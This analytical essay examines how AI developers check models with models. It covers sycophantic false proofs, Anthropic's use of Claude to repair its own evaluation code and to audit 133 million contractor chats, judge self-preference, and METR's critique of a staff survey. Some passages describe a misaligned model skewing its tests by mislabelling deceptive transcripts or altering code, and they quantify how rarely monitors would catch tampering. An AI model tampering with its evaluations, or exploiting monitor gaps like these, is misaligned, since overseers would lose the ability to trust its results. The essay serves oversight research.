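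### Whether skill protects people

Brooks could not follow the mathematics, but someone who could might not have been safer. Psychologists have debated motivated numeracy, the idea that people who are good with numbers use their skill selectively to protect what they believe. Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic introduced the idea in 2017 with an experiment in which people interpreted a small table about gun control and crime.

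*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the task. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while in cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control (75%) than of those without it (84%), but a hasty reader compares only 223 with 107 and concludes that gun control increases crime. Kahan and colleagues found that political differences in reading such tables were largest among the most numerate people. They attributed this to numerate people working out the proportions only when the hasty answer was unwelcome.

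A later study did not find this pattern. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* used a large US probability sample and tested people on gun control and four other divisive topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics (confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5), so motivated reasoning did occur. But more numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited them, and they were no more biased than others.

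That is mildly encouraging for expert overseers, though it does not make them immune. It may not apply to someone who relies on a sycophantic model's skill. A numerate person can apply her own skill to welcome and unwelcome answers alike, but Brooks drew on ChatGPT's skill almost entirely through its replies to his doubts. Nobody in the numeracy experiments had such an assistant, so we can't tell from them how much difference one would make.

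### Models that prove false theorems

The model's half of the problem is easier to measure. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) asked ten models to prove 504 false theorems. A model had created these by altering problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to make them false but plausible, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked the results. GPT-5 did best, but still "proved" 29% of the false theorems, while DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70%.

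Models usually did worse on harder problems. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 gave supposed proofs of 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it could not. This is bad for anyone with a new theory, who is likely to be asking about something the model cannot work out.

A hopeful user can also keep asking until the chatbot gives a welcome answer, which makes a wrong answer more likely. If GPT-5 had an independent 29% chance of "proving" a false theorem on each attempt, five attempts would produce at least one such proof 82% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since some false theorems are much easier to spot than others.

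In 2026 some of the same researchers published a harder test, BrokenArXiv, which uses altered claims from new research papers. A model gets full credit for rejecting the false claim or admitting it can't prove it, and half credit for quietly changing the claim into something else. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores of 71.7% for GPT-5.5, 37.7% for GPT-5.4, 16.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced all of these. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 about a month apart, which suggests developers can improve on this quickly.

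Models may not automatically get better at spotting flawed mathematics as they get better at solving problems. In BrokenMath, the better problem-solvers tended to be less sycophantic. But The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* describes a test with 99 deliberately flawed problems, on which every model spotted fewer than half of the flaws. Larger models and longer reasoning increased the number of sound problems solved, but not the number of flaws found.

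### Checks for one's own findings

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for economic theory, argues that verification must come from "a source the prover cannot satisfy by agreement". Several common pieces of advice are meant to approximate this. The evidence for them comes mostly from tests on models, not from experiments with people in Brooks's position.

The best-tested advice is to ask a neutral question. *Beyond Benchmarks* compared three ways of using a model on 56 false claims: asking for a proof, asking for a proof and then having the model criticise and revise its own work up to twice, and asking whether the claim was true or false. The researchers also asked the true-or-false question about the 56 true originals.

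| Model | Score when asked for a proof | Score with self-checking | False claims it called false | True claims it called true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 34.8% | 60.7% | 81.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 12.1% | 12.5% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 7.1% | 27.8% | 41.1% | 52.7% |

The scores in the two proof columns include half credit, so they are not exactly comparable with the others. Even so, Gemini did far better with the neutral question, much as it did for Brooks. It evidently had knowledge that it did not use when asked for a proof. The neutral question helped the other two models less, and their overall accuracy was close to chance. Self-checking was weaker because the models mostly tried to repair their faulty proofs instead of testing whether the claim was false.

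A user can go further by asking the model to find fault with the proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to act as a strict grader, read from the beginning and stop at the first step that is wrong or unjustified. This produces a specific complaint that the user can take to someone else. When Petrov and colleagues told models to validate a problem before solving it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of proving false theorems fell by 34 percentage points. But the improvement came mainly from answers that proved a corrected version of the theorem without clearly flagging the change, which a hopeful reader could easily mistake for confirmation of the original.

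A hostile checker can become too ready to reject statements. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, trained a small model to resist false mathematical statements, and it rejected 79% of the false ones but also 51.5% of the true ones. Its rejection is weak evidence that a statement is false, since it is only about 1.5 times as likely to reject a false statement as a true one. Its approval is somewhat stronger evidence that a statement is true, since it is about 2.3 times as likely to approve a true statement as a false one.

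The evidence for starting a fresh conversation is indirect. Petrov and colleagues edited some conversations so that a model appeared to have invented the false theorem itself. This raised the rate of false proofs by up to 15.6 percentage points, so removing such a history should help. A user who wants a fresh conversation should also turn off the chatbot's memory and avoid saying who made the discovery.

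A different model will not necessarily grade a proof more strictly than the model that wrote it. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, human reviewers gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs on six olympiad problems 47.0% of the marks. Claude gave its own proofs 58.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. Only GPT-5.4's grading matched the reviewers'. However, the reviewers worked after the automatic grading, so the automatic marks may have influenced them.

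Gemini's verdict in the Brooks case also relied on how implausible his claim was. That was good reasoning in May 2025, but it is weaker now. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that they covered 90 of 500 leading open problems. OpenAI withdrew only three of the manuscripts, all without computer-checked proofs. A person who claims an AI-assisted breakthrough may now be right, so a checker has to examine the work itself.

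A human expert can do that, sometimes quickly. *QEDBENCH* (2026) gives an example in which the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 "proved" a false statement by asserting that the polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain. An algebraist would see at once that they don't, but most other readers would pass over the phrase. Experts are hard to reach, though. Brooks wrote to many and almost none replied, and the four friends who saw his early chats were enthusiastic but could not judge the mathematics.

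Brooks could have made a prediction that could be proved wrong without an expert having to read the theory. These experiments did not test that remedy, but it suits a claim like his well. If chronoarithmics could break modern encryption, Brooks should have been able to decode a stranger's encrypted message by an agreed date, without the stranger's help. One cryptographer sent him puzzles to crack. Milton does not report that Brooks solved any of them, and Brooks went on believing in the theory for another week.

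## Anthropic's use of Claude to test and audit Claude

AI companies also ask models to check work that models helped produce, but unlike Brooks, they have expert staff and outside testers as well. Anthropic has disclosed more about this practice than most companies. According to *Building safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic's models grade Claude's answers in safety evaluations, with human review as an additional check. In 2026 the company disclosed two less routine cases. Claude had helped repair the software that tests it, and a Claude model had searched about 133 million exchanges for misuse after a filter failed.

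### Repairing the tests

The first disclosure is a paragraph in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports the model's capabilities and safety tests at release. Anthropic's staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the systems meant to measure it. It also warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

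Evaluation infrastructure is the software used to test a model and calculate its score. It sets up each task, carries out the model's commands, stops the run at a time limit and grades the outcome. Other code then discards broken runs and averages the rest. Any of these parts can change a score even if the model doesn't change. When Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on a set of command-line tasks, the model scored 57.5% with one program connecting it to the computer and 64.7% with OpenAI's own program. On one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skill, an experimental setup more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance.

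An honest mistake can therefore look like a finding about the model. Suppose a model can solve 120 of 200 tasks that test a dangerous skill, and its developer will take extra precautions if it solves more than half. If the time limit is too short and cuts off 30 of the 120, the model scores 45% instead of 60%, and the score doesn't look odd. If a faulty grader had instead accepted 30 wrong answers, the model would have scored 75%, and somebody would probably have looked for the reason. A team in a hurry is more likely to investigate an unwelcome score, so the bugs that go unfixed will tend to be those that produce welcome ones.

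Repeating the test would not expose the short time limit, because every run would have it. Anthropic tests several versions of each model and counts the best score among them, which guards against one version having a bad run but not against a fault in code that all the runs share.

Serious mistakes do occur in this software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. It attributes them to another firm's misconfigured test environment, which had left the models connected to the internet. Zvi Mowshowitz's critical commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic noticed the incidents only during a large retrospective review, which it began after events at OpenAI.

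A misaligned model could skew test results in a way that is harder to spot. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test transcripts show the model deceiving someone, a rate of 2%. While cleaning up the results, the model labels 15 of the 20 as crashed runs and drops them. The rate falls to 5 in 985, or about 0.5%, and the overseer sees only a short, plausible list of discarded runs. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues have seen similar behaviour in simulations, where leading models covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. Those scenarios were artificial and are not evidence that Opus 4.6 tampered with its own tests.

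### Whether the reassurance was circular

Anthropic judged that the practice posed no significant risk with Opus 4.6. It considered its current training methods unlikely to produce models with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in the model. Critics called the argument circular because the search for evidence relied on tests that Opus 4.6 had helped repair.

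I think a rough calculation is the best way to see how much the objection takes away.

Suppose there was a 1% chance beforehand that the model had such goals, and that sound tests would reveal them 80% of the time. Finding nothing would then lower the chance to about 0.2%. If the model could have spoiled half of the tests that would have exposed it, the chance would fall only to about 0.6%. The circularity makes the clean result weaker evidence, but most of the reassurance comes from the low starting chance.

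That starting figure rests largely on experience with earlier Claude models, which Anthropic assessed by similar methods, so a lasting blind spot in those methods would affect the figure too. Outside testing provides a partial check. The UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs all tested Opus 4.6, but Apollo learned little because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. This may be a wider problem. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic now thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

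Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published a few days after the release, also argued that Opus 4.6 was not capable of undermining its own alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. This argument does not depend on the model's goals. However, some of the evidence about the model's abilities comes from the same kind of infrastructure, and some comes from staff impressions, including a survey of 16 employees. The argument also gets weaker as models become more reliable.

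### Controls added or described since

The system card said Anthropic was developing mitigations but didn't name any. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes controls on Claude's work inside the company, including monitoring, reviews of code changes and closed-off test environments. According to Mowshowitz, the report considers the risk of a model deliberately undermining safety research, which would include tampering with tests.

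Claude models do much of this checking, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes how much they cover. One monitor, which runs on Opus 4.6, reads the outputs containing extended reasoning from the most common agent software. Another runs on Opus 4.8 and also sees the prompts. It reads 25% of the potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other activity involving tools. If a model tampered with a test once during that other activity, the second monitor would have a 1 in 500 chance of reading it. The model would have to tamper about 350 times before the monitor was more likely than not to have read at least one instance.

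A filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 before people read the flagged transcripts, but Mowshowitz notes that in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Opus 4.8 also reviews code changes, and it may share blind spots with the Claude model that wrote them.

Anthropic also had Claude review part of the risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. It asked the model whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. In a review that took 24 minutes, Claude began by stating its conflict of interest and called the section candid and largely faithful.

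Claude then said that one passage in the section was more reassuring than the full record supported, because a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them, but said it had not had time to address the first points in more detail.

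These criticisms are worth more than the praise, because a model that Anthropic trained might well praise a flawed report, but staff can check whether a data filter failed, regardless of who reported it. Claude also had access to far more information than most outsiders. Staff at the evaluation organisation METR reviewed the same section using only the company's internal report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

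In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, gained the power to request external reviews of risk reports, according to the version history of the safety policy that Anthropic (2023) first published. The trust had not used that power to seek another outside opinion on the August report.

### Screening 133 million exchanges

Anthropic uses classifiers to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. The August report also disclosed that these classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors converse with Claude models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors had no process that could have stopped even a low-level malicious actor.

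The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off the blocking. It also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so there was no log to review. Staff might have learned of the problem much sooner, within a day, if a simple program had sent one forbidden request through each platform daily and raised an alarm when an answer came back.

To find out what had happened, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message that people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the same breakdown as The Next Web:

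| Flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | no reading reported |
| From deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming) | 378 | 30 red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random |
| All others | 62 | all 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations touched on knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It also said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed, and it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

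The red-teaming transcripts deserved more attention than they got. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and The Next Web reports that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role could have asked for dangerous information as part of the job. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 and all 30 were harmless, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been harmful, at 95% confidence.

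The larger uncertainty is about the exchanges that Sonnet 5 did not flag. Neither news account mentions anyone reading a sample of them or gives a figure for how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 would catch. Without a sample or a figure, it is hard to know how much to trust the clean result.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose staff had read 3,000 of the unflagged exchanges, chosen at random, and found nothing bad. If a share p of all the exchanges were bad, the chance of finding none in n readings would be:

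(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The chance of a clean sample falls to 5% when np is about 3. The highest plausible rate after a clean sample is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 readings, which would take 50 hours at a minute each, that limit is 0.1%, or some 133,000 bad exchanges out of 133 million. Lowering the limit to 1,000 bad exchanges would take about 400,000 readings, or more than three years of full-time work.

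The rule also assumes that readers recognise every bad exchange they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles. Random reading works well for finding common mistakes, such as a classifier ignoring an entire language, but poorly for finding a few dangerous conversations among millions.

Anthropic can learn more about rare dangers from the flagged transcripts, provided it knows how often Sonnet 5 flags harmful conversations. If Sonnet 5 flags nine in ten, even two harmful conversations would probably have produced at least one flagged transcript. The next table shows how many harmful conversations could have taken place with at least a 5% chance that Sonnet 5 flagged none of them.

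| Harmful conversations Sonnet 5 catches | Number that could all have escaped |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | about 300 |

Measuring the catch rate takes much less work than reading the unflagged exchanges. Staff could mix 300 conversations that experts consider harmful into the material and count how many Sonnet 5 flags. If it flagged them all, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 1%, at least for conversations like those 300.

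The table's figures assume that misses are independent, and this is the assumption most affected by using one Claude model to check others. Claude models learn to refuse dangerous requests even without a separate filter, so the harmful conversations in which a model did help would tend to be those it failed to recognise as harmful. Sonnet 5 has similar training and may fail to recognise them too. Its catch rate on those conversations could be far lower than its rate on planted examples that any Claude model would recognise.

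Sampling people instead of exchanges would also fit the threat better, because Anthropic bases its reassurance on the assumption that real help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. Contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each. If reviewers examined the records of 3,000 randomly chosen contractors and found no misuse, then by the rule of three, at most about 50 of the 50,000 contractors could be offenders. The reviewers would need software, preferably built on another company's model, to pick out the conversations about biology.

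### Judges that favour their own work

A model may also be biased when it grades its own output. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had language models compare summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries higher than those written by people or other models, even when human readers considered them equally good. They could often recognise their own writing, and when the researchers trained models to recognise it better, their preference for it grew. Removing the author's name from a text may therefore not be enough to make a model judge it neutrally.

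Some of this preference is deserved, since a strong model's answers often are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) used questions with checkable answers to separate deserved preference from bias. Stronger models were more often right to prefer their own answers. But when a stronger model's own answer was wrong, it was also more likely to prefer that answer to a correct one. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this problem. A stronger judge can therefore give an overseer better verdicts on average and still be worse at recognizing its own mistakes.

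Self-preference matters little in the contractor audit, because Sonnet 5 was reading messages that people had written. It matters more when Claude grades Claude's answers or analyses its own test results. Anthropic evidently takes it seriously, since the Opus 4.6 system card includes an evaluation of it.

Using another company's model reduces self-preference but doesn't remove the errors that models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even across developers.

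*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) links the two problems. Model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The paper also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. In the proof-grading experiment described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 graded its own proofs too generously, but Gemini was even more generous.

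### Limits on self-checking

Based on this evidence, developers should not let a model be the sole judge of its own work or a closely related model's. They can still ask the model to look for faults, as Anthropic did with the risk report, because people can investigate any faults it claims to find. But developers need evidence from another source before relying on the model's approval.

A judge model from a different developer can help, but less so if it tends to miss the same harmful transcripts as Claude. Two judges that each miss 10% of harmful transcripts would both miss 1% of them if their errors were unrelated, but 5.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because Anthropic is unlikely to want to send a competitor conversations about weapons or details of an unreleased model. It could instead run another developer's open-weight model on its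 own computers, but that judge would be somewhat less capable.

People should also read some of the transcripts that the models pass, even if the sample is too small to rule out rare dangers. They may notice a kind of problem that nobody told the model to look for. Shi and colleagues found that a model's mistakes overlapped less with human raters' than with a second model's, which is a reason to use scarce human time on this review. Staff could choose part of the sample at random and part from transcripts that the judge almost flagged. They could also add planted cases to measure how much the model and the readers each miss.

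The most useful restriction on evaluation infrastructure is probably to freeze the tests before the new model can work on them. Staff would finalize the tasks, the grading code and the rules for discarding runs, and keep a copy that the model cannot change. Bugs will still turn up, so before accepting a repair, the team could run the original and repaired code on an older model whose score it already knows. If a repair that should affect only crashed runs moves the older model's score from 40% to 31%, someone has to explain the difference.

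This would catch many honest errors and some crude tampering. It would miss a change that affects only the new model, such as one triggered by the way that model formats its answers. A person, or a model from another developer, would still need to read the changes and compare the discarded runs with the original transcripts. Doing this properly takes time, and a shortage of time was part of the reason Anthropic's staff had turned to Claude.

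Frozen tests also go out of date. Opus 4.6 had already scored about 100% on one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and tests can leak into training data, as Claude pointed out in its review. Developers therefore have to replace tests between releases and run old and new models on both the old and new tests for a while, so they don't mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

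## A staff survey on a dangerous capability and its outside review

Tests also become less useful once models can pass them. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of its tests could no longer help, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In a review published in May, the evaluation organisation METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but considered the evidence for it inadequate.

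Anthropic asks this question because a model that can do AI research might speed up AI progress so much that the company's methods for assessing and controlling risk could not keep up. Under its policy at the time, a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company would then have to meet a particular security standard and argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic already met the standard and wrote the argument anyway, so the answer made little difference to the release. It mattered more later that month, when Anthropic gave the model's limited abilities as its reason for rating the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

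One set of tests used scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects. A score below 0.6 would have ruled the capability out, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. On another set, which asks a model to improve machine-learning code, it crossed the thresholds on most tasks but fell short on a few. Its compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, for example, passed 66% of the complex tests and needed to pass 90%. Anthropic also found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed but a junior researcher would have found straightforward. Still, the company described its case for ruling out the capability as "more tenuous than for any previous model".

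### How five answers became none

In the survey, staff judged whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work). Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with a yes, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the system card, all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic therefore reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It had not decided in advance how many yeses would count as crossing it, though it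 would have expected "many" from staff across most of the company.

The system card gives the original split and describes the follow-up. The February risk report omits both and states only that no participant believed the model met the threshold, so someone who read only that report would not learn that almost a third of respondents had first given a worrying answer. The report's summary also describes Opus 4.6 as "far from" automating research in key fields, while the system card had put the model in a "gray zone" with an unclear margin. The two phrases refer to different levels of capability, since automating a whole field is much harder than replacing one junior employee.

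In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz responded to the use of a staff survey with "Yikes". He agreed with the release decision and thought other companies' systems were worse, but he thought the formal process for making such decisions had broken down.

### METR's objections

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) has two versions. The original covers the risk report as METR received it, and the updated one allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR rated each objection as minor, significant or critical. It used "critical" only for problems likely to change the report's conclusion, and found none.

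| Objection | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer covered every probability under 50% | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge what AI can do in their own work | Significant |
| AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it | Significant |
| The report gives no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| Anthropic counted one missing answer as a no | Significant (original version only) |
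| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording pointed towards a no | Minor |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor |

The first objection alone is enough to show that the survey does not support the conclusion. The most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% had to choose the same answer. If all 16 employees had put it at 40%, Anthropic could still have truthfully reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, but that would not be a reason to call the risk very low. METR recommends adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

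The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is the next level of safeguards. At the start, staff read that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling that level out or in. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR was concerned that staff might take their cue from this wording, since they saw the expected answer before giving their own. It did not object to telling staff the survey's purpose.

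The small sample matters less than it may seem. If the 16 had been a random sample of technical staff and had all clearly said no, up to about 17% of their colleagues could still have said yes, at 95% confidence. Surveying 200 people would lower that limit to about 1.5%, but it would not correct errors caused by a misleading question or by a misconception that everyone in the company shared.

METR learned through correspondence that one of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly said the chance was under 50%. Anthropic had counted this person's answer as a no, and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR suggested reporting that one participant had not answered and that the other 15 had put the chance below 50% after follow-up. One answer in 16 changes little by itself, but counting it as a no made the result look unanimous, and nobody outside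 the company could have found the mistake from the published documents.

### Checking only the alarming answers

METR was concerned that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than on a form. It saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But following up only with people who gave alarming answers biases a result even if nobody feels pressured.

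Suppose 20 employees take a survey like this one. If they all understood the question, ten would say yes and ten would say no, but two on each side misread it and give the wrong answer. The company can then talk to some or all of the employees, and each conversation clears up any misunderstanding.

| Whom the company talks to | Recorded as yes | People recorded wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 4 |
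| Only those who said yes | 8 | 2 |
| Only those who said no | 12 | 2 |
| Everyone | 10 | 0 |

The first answers give the right total because two mistaken yeses cancel out two mistaken noes. Following up only with the people who said yes corrects the mistaken yeses but leaves the mistaken noes, so the total becomes too low even though more of the individual answers are right. Everyone is honest, and the bias comes entirely from the choice of whom to follow up with.

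In the real survey, the follow-up removed all five worrying answers, which suggests that the question was easy to misunderstand. If each of the other 11 people had a 10% chance of misunderstanding it too, there was a 69% chance that at least one of them did. Anyone who did might have answered yes if they had understood the question, and Anthropic did not report checking for such misunderstandings.

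Some of the company's calls to respondents were defensible, because an answer that conflicts with the rest of a person's form is worth checking. But the same rule should apply in both directions. Respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their own productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%. Someone who reported a very large gain but called replacement unlikely would have warranted a call as much as someone who reported a small gain but called it likely.

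Unlike motivated reasoning, this kind of unequal checking can happen even when no one wants a particular answer. If a team investigates surprising results and its members all share the same expectations, the results that fit those expectations go unchecked. The team can prevent this by deciding whom to recontact before it sees any answers. If it cannot call everyone, it can call a random sample from each group, ideally using an interviewer who doesn't know the first answers. It should also publish the first answers beside the revised ones, as Anthropic did in the system card.

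### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR also doubted that staff could answer the question well, partly because of its experiment on AI and productivity. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

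Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut that time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning also expected large time savings when METR asked them for forecasts.

The trial is a limited guide to other people's productivity. It had few participants, the estimated slowdown was barely statistically significant, and the developers knew their projects so well that AI had unusually little to add. It is stronger evidence that people can work with a tool for weeks and still be wrong about whether it saves them time.

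METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the returning developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, though neither result was statistically significant. METR thought both results probably understated the benefit, because some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment was losing the tasks on which AI helped most. METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but no longer trusted the design to measure by how much.

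The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as a measure of AI tools, but the gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured is still a reason to be cautious about surveys. It is less clear whether that gap makes the findings of the Opus 4.6 survey more or less convincing. If Anthropic's staff overrated AI as the developers in the trial did, their doubts about Opus 4.6 would be more convincing, since even people inclined to overrate the model thought it could not replace a colleague.

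The survey question was harder than the trial's, however, because respondents had to predict what the model could do with tools that did not yet exist. METR was especially sceptical of such predictions from people who had spent little time with the model. Earlier Anthropic surveys had concentrated on heavy users. For Opus 4.6 the company deliberately included people from general research and maintenance roles, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. This made the sample more representative but probably less familiar with the model at its best. Some of the respondents' experience was also with earlier versions of the model.

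METR still uses self-reports. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's announcement that it surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026 about how they use AI at work. Surveys are cheap, and some questions have no better source of evidence. METR advised Anthropic to improve its staff survey and add measurements that do not depend on opinion, such as how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient and how much the company spends on different inputs to research.

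Such measurements would also help address METR's objection about partial automation. If people only chose the research directions and AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis, research would not be fully automated, but progress could still become much faster. In its February report, Anthropic estimated with low confidence that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July now specifies what acceleration would count. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, so a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold improvement.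 This definition relies much less on what staff believe about a hypothetical colleague, but the company may observe the doubling only after it has begun.

### Evidence that came after the release

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but for reasons that Anthropic had not given. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of science. In a post accompanying the two versions, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in the risk report alone.

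METR rated an objection "critical" only if it put the conclusion in doubt, and by May there was little doubt about the conclusion. METR says that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have rated some objections critical if the answers had not satisfied it. A reader who sees "no critical issues" might therefore think better of Anthropic's argument than METR did.

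The evidence from public use also came too late to justify releasing the model, because there could be none until Anthropic had released it. There would never be any for a model that a company used only internally. In those cases the company's own evidence has to be good enough.

METR (2026) had used similar evidence in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Public use is probably better evidence about ability than about sabotage. Thousands of researchers would like to automate their work, and anyone who succeeded would have good reason to say so. A model that behaved badly only in rare circumstances, or only inside an AI company, could go unnoticed for much longer. Even on ability,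 outsiders may lack tools as good as the experimental setup that more than doubled the model's performance on one of Anthropic's tests.

### An aircraft that everyone thought was safe

The British military learned from a fatal accident how misleading a good record can be. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, devoted much of *The Nimrod Review* (2009) to the aircraft's safety case. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

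BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became largely a paperwork exercise. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. He concluded that a careful assessment would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

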